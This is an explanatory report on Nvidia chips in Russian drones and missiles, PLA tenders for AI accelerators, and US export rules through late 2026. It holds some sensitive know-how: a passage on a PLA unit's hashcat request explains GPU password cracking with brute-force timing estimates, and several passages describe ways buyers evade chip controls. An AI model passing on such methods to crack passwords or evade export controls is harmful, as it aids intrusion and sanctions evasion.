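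On 6 July, a Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believed the drone had no human pilot. In their account, Russian operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and once close, it selected the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

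They believed this partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. A missing antenna is weak evidence by itself, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without AI. But the Jetson Orin in the drone was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts found terrain pictures on it for navigation, as well as code that showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

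Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". People had chosen the place and the type of target, and the drone selected a target from the objects it detected there. In earlier AI drones on both sides, a human pilot selected the target, and the software only kept the drone locked on to it during the final approach.

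Outsiders have checked some of this account. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two unexploded Molniyas. The reporters photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. This settled the identity of the hardware. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out, so the account of that drone's role still depends on Ukrainian testimony. The fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the case in November and found no credible evidence that the reporting was false. According to Jackson, it gave no rating because it lacked primary evidence.

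Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine has been testing its own drones that select targets independently in Crimea, and there are no reports of deaths from those tests.

### The S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile launched from Su-57 fighters or large combat drones. The missile has a range of about 300 kilometres and a 250-kilogram warhead. The agency told Ukrainian media that the component "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile, according to Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*.

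Some press accounts went further. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* cites analysts who think the Jetson processes pictures from a Chinese Honpho camera, finds targets and corrects the missile's course until impact. But according to Levytska, the agency found that camera in a different weapon, a jet-powered drone. The confusion probably arose because the agency published 35 components from several weapons at once. Without the camera, there is little public evidence that the missile recognises targets visually. The module could also be matching terrain or processing data from another sensor.

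HotHardware identifies the module from its markings as a Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, packaged in October 2025. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* cites the War & Sanctions database, which gives March 2025 as the date of manufacture. On either date, the module was new when it reached Russia and was in a missile within a year and a half.

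### Why these modules work in weapons

The modules' low power use explains much of this. The Lancet has a range of about 40 kilometres and a top speed of 80 to 110 kilometres an hour, according to its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, so a flight to the edge of its range might last half an hour. In that time, a 25-watt module uses 12.5 watt-hours, about as much as a phone battery holds and a small fraction of what an H200 would need.

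A drone also needs far less computing than a data centre. A small recognition model that performs 30 billion operations on each picture and examines 30 pictures a second would need 0.9 trillion operations a second. The Orin NX in the S-71M can reach 157 trillion. No program gets near that peak, but even at a tenth of it, the module would have about 17 times the speed this model requires, so it could also match terrain at the same time or use a larger model.

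Beskrestnov noticed that the Molniya had the same onboard equipment as the V2U, and he believes Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network. If he is right, Russian engineers can improve their recognition software on one drone and install it on another without designing new electronics, because the modules are programmable.

Each module is a complete computer, and companies such as Leetop sell the board that connects it to cameras and power. The V2U's builders could therefore buy both ready-made and spend their time on the flight software.

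A chip's price matters because the weapon carrying it is used only once. Kramer estimates that the modules in the Molniyas cost a few hundred dollars each. If a $1,000 drone hits its target three times in ten because jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $500 module that doubles the success rate would lower that to $2,500. An accelerator costs too much for any plausible gain in accuracy to justify it.

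The chip also has to work for only one flight, so it doesn't need to survive years of heat, vibration or radiation. An army that loses one drone in twenty to faulty computers can launch 105 instead of 100, which is much cheaper than putting every module through military qualification. A failure matters more in a cruise missile, because each one costs far more. The S-71M's designers nevertheless seem to have accepted an ordinary commercial module, though they may have tested or protected it in ways that weren't visible in the wreckage.

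These chips are also easier to obtain. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) points out that US restrictions on sales of AI accelerators do not cover less powerful hardware that runs AI models locally. Buyers in most countries, though not Russia, can order a Jetson like any other electronic part.

### Nvidia's reply and the case for tracing

Nvidia has responded similarly each time its chips have been found in weapons. In 2025, it told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules are "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and start-ups, that they "are not available in Russia" and that it did not design them for military purposes. It threatened to cut off any distributor that violated US export controls. In August 2026, it added that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it "cannot track products after they are sold".

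OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022, a year before the Orin NX came out. The module in the missile must therefore have come through someone else. A module made in 2025 had little time to be used by a first owner before it went into a weapon, so this one seems at least as likely to have come new from a distributor or equipment maker as second-hand. Trade records exist for earlier modules. Jackson cites a Reuters report that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including Jetson TX2 systems, entered Russia through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023.

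The term "consumer-grade" accurately describes who can buy the modules, but they can still be suitable for weapons. A delivery drone needs much the same computer to recognise a landing site as an attack drone needs to recognise a fuel tank.

According to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*, Ukrainian military intelligence said the discovery showed the need for tighter sanctions, and it publishes the components it finds to help partners block their supply. When the agency announced the V2U findings, it also identified two Russian and two Chinese companies that supplied or assembled the drone's parts.

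Faragasso wants manufacturers to take more responsibility by selling some critical parts directly, ending shipments of certain items to China, and making distributors check who the final user is. Direct sales would let one compliance department see every suspicious order, but for a product that Nvidia markets to students and hobbyists, they would also burden many harmless customers.

Supporters of tracing can point out that Russian designers often reuse parts. CAR found the same satellite navigation module in four models of missile, so blocking its supply would affect all four. The Jetson Orin could be a similar weak point, since Russia uses it in several drones and at least one missile. Some evidence also suggests that Russia would rather not depend on Chinese replacements. The MS001 uses a Xilinx chip for a function that Chinese chips performed in earlier versions.

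Russia has replaced foreign parts when it had to. In the Kh-69 missile that Conflict Armament Research examined in August 2024, Russian companies made 29% of the components dated 2021 and 94% of those dated 2024. That is only one missile, and many of its parts were simple ones such as voltage converters. Drones are far more dependent on imports. Of more than 1,400 parts with an identifiable brand in 20 Shahed-type drones, all but 15 were foreign.

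An AI module is much harder to replace than a voltage converter, and Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia still can't make full substitutes for foreign high-tech components. But a small recognition model needs only a fraction of an Orin's speed, so a weaker chip would probably be good enough for many drones. Cutting off the Jetson would force Russian engineers to rewrite and retest their software, which might take months, but it probably wouldn't end their use of AI in drones.

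Even a modest delay may be worth the effort, and recent finds are the easiest to trace. Nvidia may not know who owns a module after several resales, but the module's markings can identify the first distributor. The module in the S-71M was first sold in 2025 or later, so that distributor should still have the invoice.

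## What Chinese military purchase documents show

When a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes a tender, it often names the chip it wants and describes the task, but outsiders can't be sure that the chip ever arrived. The wreckage of a weapon proves that an army had a certain chip, but gives few clues to what else its engineers wanted chips for. Tenders are also among the best public evidence on data-centre accelerators, which don't turn up on battlefields.

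In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) think that PLA units describe sensitive projects so openly in these requests to attract suppliers from among commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry.

### The records and the studies

A military unit usually starts a purchase by publishing a request. Companies bid, the unit announces a winner, the two sides sign a contract, and the supplier delivers. Public records generally stop at the award or the contract. According to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing a winner. An award is therefore better evidence than a request that the unit received the goods, though some suppliers may still fail to deliver.

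*Silicon Twist*, an early study of these records published by CSET in 2022, looked for AI chips in contracts from PLA units and state-owned defence companies. It found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei.

For their much larger 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find AI-related requests. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves. They left most semiconductor requests for later work, so their report is better evidence of what the PLA wants AI for than of which chips it buys. McFaul and Bresnick, two of the three researchers, covered chips in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes requests for American hardware and for Chinese AI models.

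The most detailed study of chip purchases comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the work of John Costello, a former White House cyber official, who also traced the companies behind the deals. Reuters compared tenders with patents and research papers in October 2025, and Baptista reviewed university purchases for Reuters a year later.

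| Study | Records | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 24 contracts | 2020 | 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by US companies |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023 to 2024 | Mostly small, quick projects and no major weapon systems |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents | 2023 to 2026 | Hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware |
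| WireScreen | More than 3,800 records | 2019 to 2025 | More than 540 requests for named chips, and 374 companies in the supply network |
| Reuters | Hundreds of papers, patents and tenders | About two years to 2025 | 35 patent applications citing Nvidia's A100 and 15 citing Huawei's Ascend |
| Baptista | 26 purchase and company records | 2026 | Universities buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips, several of them with close military links |

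The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, appears in 177 of WireScreen's records, more than any other chip. The A800, a version that Nvidia adapted for China to comply with US limits, appears in another 70. Together they make up 46% of the 540 records. The newer H100 appears in 58 records and its adapted version, the H800, in 17. Some of these requests predate US restrictions on the chip requested, so the totals don't measure how often the PLA tried to evade the restrictions.

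The totals may also include some purchases twice. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases of American technology and had to list them again in another form. But the totals leave out secret purchases, which none of the studies can count. Units that run the most sensitive programmes are probably the least likely to publish a tender, so the public records may overrepresent routine research.

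The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not that the chips were delivered. They therefore cannot prove Costello's claim to the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. For example, The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that in 2022 the company Sitonholy won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. No record shows whether it fulfilled the contract, though in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring US goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

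Patents are better evidence than purchase documents that military researchers use the chips. In June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on a system that detects targets in images taken from a distance, and stated that it had trained the system's model on A100s. Reuters could not tell whether chips like these had reached China before the 2022 restrictions.

### What the units wanted the chips for

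In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. McFaul and Bresnick don't say which objects the laboratory meant to study. In military research, such work usually concerns how an aircraft, ship or missile reflects radar and gives off heat. Engineers can use the results to recognise an enemy's equipment or make their own harder to detect.

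The laboratory planned to use two Chinese language models, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion. The researchers would probably have used them to help write simulation programs or analyze data, since a language model doesn't calculate radar reflections by itself.

The size of the order gives a further clue. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model fills 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Two H100s can therefore hold it, and one can hold the Qwen model. The laboratory may have wanted the other chips to serve many users, or to retrain the models on its own data. A common way of retraining a whole model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

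70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is just enough. But sixteen chips also fill two standard servers, which may be the only reason for the number.

In January 2024, a Beijing unit of the Cyberspace Force sought four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Computer systems normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. Someone who has stolen a list of hashes can scramble one guess after another until a result matches a hash on the list. GPUs are good at this because their many calculating units can test different guesses at the same time.

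Even a few servers can quickly crack short passwords protected by a weak, old type of hash. The 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard can form 95⁸, or about 6.6 million billion, eight-character passwords. If the four servers held 32 chips, and each chip tested 50 billion guesses a second against such a hash, they would try every one in about 70 minutes. Trying every twelve-character password would take more than 10,000 years, and modern hashes are deliberately slow to compute. This task doesn't require fast links between the chips or any use of AI, though Costello thinks the unit might also have trained an AI system to hack.

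Several requests concern simulation. A July 2025 tender sought a server with Nvidia H20s, another chip adapted for China, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick think this could be useful for modelling weapons, but the tender's wording is too vague to establish that. The New York Times reports that the buyers in WireScreen's records include units that simulate nuclear explosions. The A100 handles the 64-bit arithmetic of such simulations well, which may be one reason buyers still want a chip that Nvidia replaced years ago.

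Most of these projects look experimental. Probasco and colleagues found that the typical request had a relatively small budget and a deadline of three to six months. Some requests were ambitious, such as one from a unit that wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such requests are weak evidence that the PLA can already do these things.

### Suppliers, universities and rented chips

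The 374 companies that WireScreen traced range from large listed firms to businesses with a single employee. Some switched from food trading to GPU distribution on the day they changed their names. Costello told The New York Times that the military needed about a year to adapt to the export controls and sometimes lowered its technical requirements.

Chips can also be a small item in an unrelated contract. The Wire China reports that in late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 construction contract that included four Nvidia workstations. Someone searching only for computer purchases could easily miss such a contract.

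Some suppliers have official ties to Nvidia. In July 2026, The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partners with purchase records and found that at least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 from blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Many of these deals may not have involved Nvidia's chips, and one partner told the publication that none of its military contracts did. Nvidia replied that companies in its partner network do not necessarily receive its products.

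University purchases can be hard to classify as military or civilian. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the United States has had it on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026, the university bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known local company. But Baptista reports that the chips were for its management school, which is unlikely to do missile research.

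In January, the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each to rent access to servers with eight H200s, to adapt AI models and train them by trial and error. One contract cost 441,700 yuan, almost exactly what the management school paid for each H200 it bought. If the contract covered a single server, the school got eight H200s for seven months at that price.

Renting is even more convenient for a buyer who can't import chips legally, because there is no shipment for customs officers to stop. WireScreen found a 20-million-yuan agreement under which the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force could buy GPU time from the company Paratera. Baptista found H800s offered to another institution at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, 20 million yuan would pay for 2 million chip-hours, or about 228 chips running continuously for a year.

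Other reviews found purchases on a similar scale. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* reports that military-linked universities have tried to get H200s since June 2025, through brokers and rental contracts and often in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* cites a Reuters finding that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025. The investigative group C4ADS (2026) counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought in about half a year.

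### Civilian models in military use

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without possessing any. McFaul and Bresnick distinguish between a unit buying or renting the chips and the PLA adopting an AI model that a civilian company trained on them.

Chinese military tenders from 2025 sought civilian AI models for varied uses. In March, a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Other tenders called for DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

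The Wire China cites Epoch AI research on 130 models that Chinese developers brought out from 2017 to 2024, which found that they had used Western hardware to train over 90% of them. According to Seed Daily, a US House committee concluded from company documents that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. In its letter, the committee acknowledged that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner.

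Banning chip sales only to the Chinese military would not stop it from using AI models trained on American chips. If the United States stopped every chip from reaching the PLA but let a Chinese internet company buy 50,000 accelerators, the company could train a large model over several months and publish its parameters. A military unit could then download the parameters, which customs inspections could not catch. It could run the model on a few Chinese-made chips, because running a model for a limited number of users takes far less hardware than training it.

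CSET identified much of this problem in 2022, before China's language models were important. The PLA often bought finished AI systems from companies and universities that used American chips, and rules aimed at military buyers did not easily cover those suppliers. CSET proposed controls based on a chip's technical features, regardless of the buyer.

The civilian market is also far larger than anything in the tenders. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards worth over $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026), though Nvidia has warned that it may not be able to fill the orders. To stop civilian chips from contributing to military AI, a government would have to restrict a trade of this size, which would greatly harm the sellers and customers with no military connection.

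How much the PLA would lose from such restrictions depends on which models it needs. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's best commercial laboratories would eventually slow the military too. That is plausible for cyberattack, where better models make new kinds of attack possible. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding from September that a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. But the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s chose models of only 70 and 32 billion parameters, which were well behind the leading systems even in 2025. Units can keep using such models regardless of future chip sales.

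Chip restrictions also work less well once Chinese companies train on Chinese hardware. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu already uses Huawei chips for training. Chip restrictions also don't prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. McFaul and Bresnick add that DeepSeek and other laboratories reportedly trained their models partly on the output of American ones.

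### Does the Chinese military need Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested. He also said that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for its armed forces to depend on American technology. He told Reuters that small numbers of old, second-hand chips don't enable anything new and that military use would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance.

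He is right about the quantities. If each of WireScreen's 540 requests had been for sixteen chips, the total would be 8,640, spread over seven years and many separate units. The largest contract in the study, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. With eight accelerators per node, the cluster would have 3,792, less than 4% of 100,000. It may well have had fewer, since the price was about $116,000 per node, less than Northwestern Polytechnical paid for two H200s.

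But the comparison with 100,000 chips rules out only one use, training the very largest models. The tasks in the tenders, such as cracking passwords, simulating airflow and running a 70-billion-parameter model, need far fewer chips. Sixteen H100s may be enough for a laboratory with sixteen researchers. The description of the chips as old and second-hand also fits the A100 much better than the H200, which military-linked universities were trying to get in 2025 and 2026.

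The claim about domestic supply is harder to judge. Huawei alone has made millions of accelerators, though many contain dies from TSMC, and the PLA could presumably get priority if it needed a few thousand. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in November that Chinese AI chips still trail Nvidia's. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reports that the commission called the gap in computing power considerable and listed Nvidia's CUDA programming software among the areas where China still lags. Slower chips can still be good enough for many military tasks, but a team whose programs already run on CUDA must rewrite and test them before switching, which helps explain why it would keep requesting Nvidia chips.

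Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree". This suggests that Chinese researchers had at least some need for the chips.

The tenders partly support Nvidia's argument about trust. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of them require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and found growing use of contractors that claim to rely entirely on Chinese hardware. Reuters could not verify all of those tenders but found demand for Huawei chips. CSET had found no such demand in the 2020 contracts it studied, so the PLA seems to be moving towards Chinese suppliers.

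A requirement for domestic hardware doesn't always exclude Nvidia, however. WireScreen found that units often wanted Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which made the purchases look Chinese on paper. Live in the Future describes a similar discovery by Cheung and a colleague in tenders from late 2025, mostly from civilian universities. The buyers asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, which matched Nvidia's H200 and no Chinese chip in production. Some of the apparent move to Chinese hardware may therefore be purchases of Nvidia chips labeled as domestic.

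Armies depend on a rival's technology when it is the best they can get. Russia puts American modules in the drones it uses against Ukraine, which the United States has armed. China's generals may well refuse to put an Nvidia chip in a missile or a command system that has to work during a blockade. They have much less reason to keep Nvidia chips out of a laboratory, where a broken chip delays a project and the finished model can later run on other chips.

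Even if the PLA used only Chinese chips, sales of Nvidia chips to civilian companies could still help it. China can't yet make as many accelerators as its companies want, so each one the military takes means one fewer for civilian buyers. If those buyers can order from Nvidia instead, the military's use of domestic chips does less harm to the economy. The "millions to spare" cited in Nvidia's defence are available partly because Chinese companies have had foreign chips to use instead.

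## US export rules and the records of licences and diversion

US export rules restrict AI chips in two main ways. Controls on users and uses require a licence when an exporter knows that a chip is going to an army or into a weapon, even if the chip is slow. Performance controls require a licence for every chip above a certain speed going to certain countries, so they apply to a Chinese games company as well as to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

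Until October 2022, the United States tried to keep AI chips from the Chinese military mainly by restricting exports to certain users and for certain uses. These restrictions work only if the exporter knows, or has good reason to suspect, who the final user is. Chinese military units often bought chips or finished AI systems from civilian suppliers, and the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces under a policy known as military-civil fusion.

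In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, set performance limits on chips sold to any buyer in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its revision of the rules a year later, gives the purpose as limiting China's ability to get technologies it needs "to modernize its military capabilities". BIS kept the older controls, so selling a chip to a Chinese military buyer may require a licence even if the chip is far below the performance limits.

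### How the rules score a chip

The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which for a chip's published speed works out as

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

If a chip can work with several lengths of number, the highest result counts. Multiplying by the bit length makes the results comparable. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about half as many 16-bit ones, and both give the same score:

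1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia advertises twice that speed, 3,958 trillion operations a second. Its figure applies only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because the model contains many zeros in a regular pattern. The export rules use the speed without this shortcut.

The largest Jetson Orin's advertised 275 trillion operations a second also depend on skipping zeros. Without this shortcut, it reaches about 138 trillion, which gives a score of about 1,100. This is below the main threshold, which has been 4,800 since 2023. Lower thresholds start at 1,600 and apply to chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, but the Orin's score is below these too. The rules also exempt most chips below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centres.

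| Chip | 8-bit operations a second, without the shortcut | TPP | Treatment of exports to civilian buyers in China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin, largest version | about 138 trillion | about 1,100 | Below the performance thresholds |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | Licence needed, case-by-case review possible |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | Licence needed, case-by-case review possible |
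| AMD MI325X | about 2,615 trillion | about 20,900 | Licence needed, case-by-case review possible |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 trillion | about 36,000 | Licence needed, refusal expected |

TPP is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training large models, but a poor one to how useful it is in a weapon. An H200's TPP is about 14 times that of an Orin, but only the Orin fits in a drone. US sanctions on Russia cover ordinary electronics, so they ban the Orin there regardless of its TPP. For China, only the controls on military users and uses restrict the sale of an Orin to a missile factory.

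### From 2022 to 2025

The 2022 limits applied to chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, so the limits then covered both chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of only about 2,370. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US control over goods made abroad and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory.

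The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the parameters of some closed AI models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

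### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the president's decision into practice in January 2026. Until then, officials refused nearly all applications to sell such chips to China, under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, though the MI325X is within about half a percent of the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

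The US reviews licence applications case by case only for chips exported from the United States. Direct exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China to qualify. An independent American laboratory checks samples from each shipment. The presumption of denial also applies to sales to a Chinese company's data centres abroad, so the rule treats Tencent's purchases for a site in China more favourably than its purchases for one in Singapore.

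To qualify, the exporter has to certify several things:

- The sale won't delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- Exports of the product to China will add up to no more than 50% of the processing performance shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there.
- The chips aren't for a military or military-intelligence user or use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
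- The buyer will screen its own customers and won't give such users remote access.
- The buyer has described its physical security, and the exporter has listed any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The cap is easy to apply to a single product. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could ship at most 500,000 to China.

The non-military certification is much weaker, because the exporter relies largely on what the buyer tells it. BIS can check the answers by any method it chooses, but the buyer may change its plans after delivery. The laboratory tests only confirm the performance of sample chips before export, and the rule includes no technical means of tracking chips afterwards.

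Under another condition, if a buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its tenants may pass the parameters of models trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. They also can't give military users remote access to these models. Read literally, the condition would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the parameters of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. By using published parameters, a military unit could benefit from civilian chips without buying any. However, a published model carries no reliable sign of which chips it was trained on, and the condition doesn't cover a company that uses all its chips itself.

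Members of Congress from both parties objected to the new policy and saw Chinese technological advances as a threat to American power (Washington Examiner, *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*). At a House hearing the day after officials signed the rule, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that more American chips could greatly help China's military ambitions (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

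### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could avoid much of this by renting chips abroad. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

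It was also unclear for a year whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad could buy chips. The Diffusion Rule had contained a licence requirement for them, and when the administration stopped enforcing that rule, it didn't say whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that such sales needed a licence but that companies could keep running the chips they already had. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington policy institute that favours stronger controls, argues that an unknown but probably large number of chips went to Chinese companies through this gap.

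The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. For H200s, that is

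12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or about 95 servers of eight. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds up data centres that share work over a network. It also covers chips already abroad, if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

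The threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of the largest models, but a Chinese laboratory with 758 H200s could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its leading model at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. Sixteen H200s, enough for many of the projects in Chinese military tenders, are about 2% of the threshold.

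The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives explicitly military reasons for the change. It states that China and other countries could use models trained on rented chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and for cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because an executive order told US agencies to use it in place of "Artificial Intelligence". An "SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary AI chip, and the term does not indicate how capable the models are.

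The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' own sites there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and any that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls under the rule.

Foundries and packaging companies already had to assume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that assumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which exports of such chips need a licence. This makes it harder to repeat the Sophgo affair, in which dies that TSMC made for a Chinese customer ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

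The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the text, partly because it makes contestable statements about whether past rental deals were legal. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

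### What the licence records show

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of applications to sell H200 and MI325X chips to China. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

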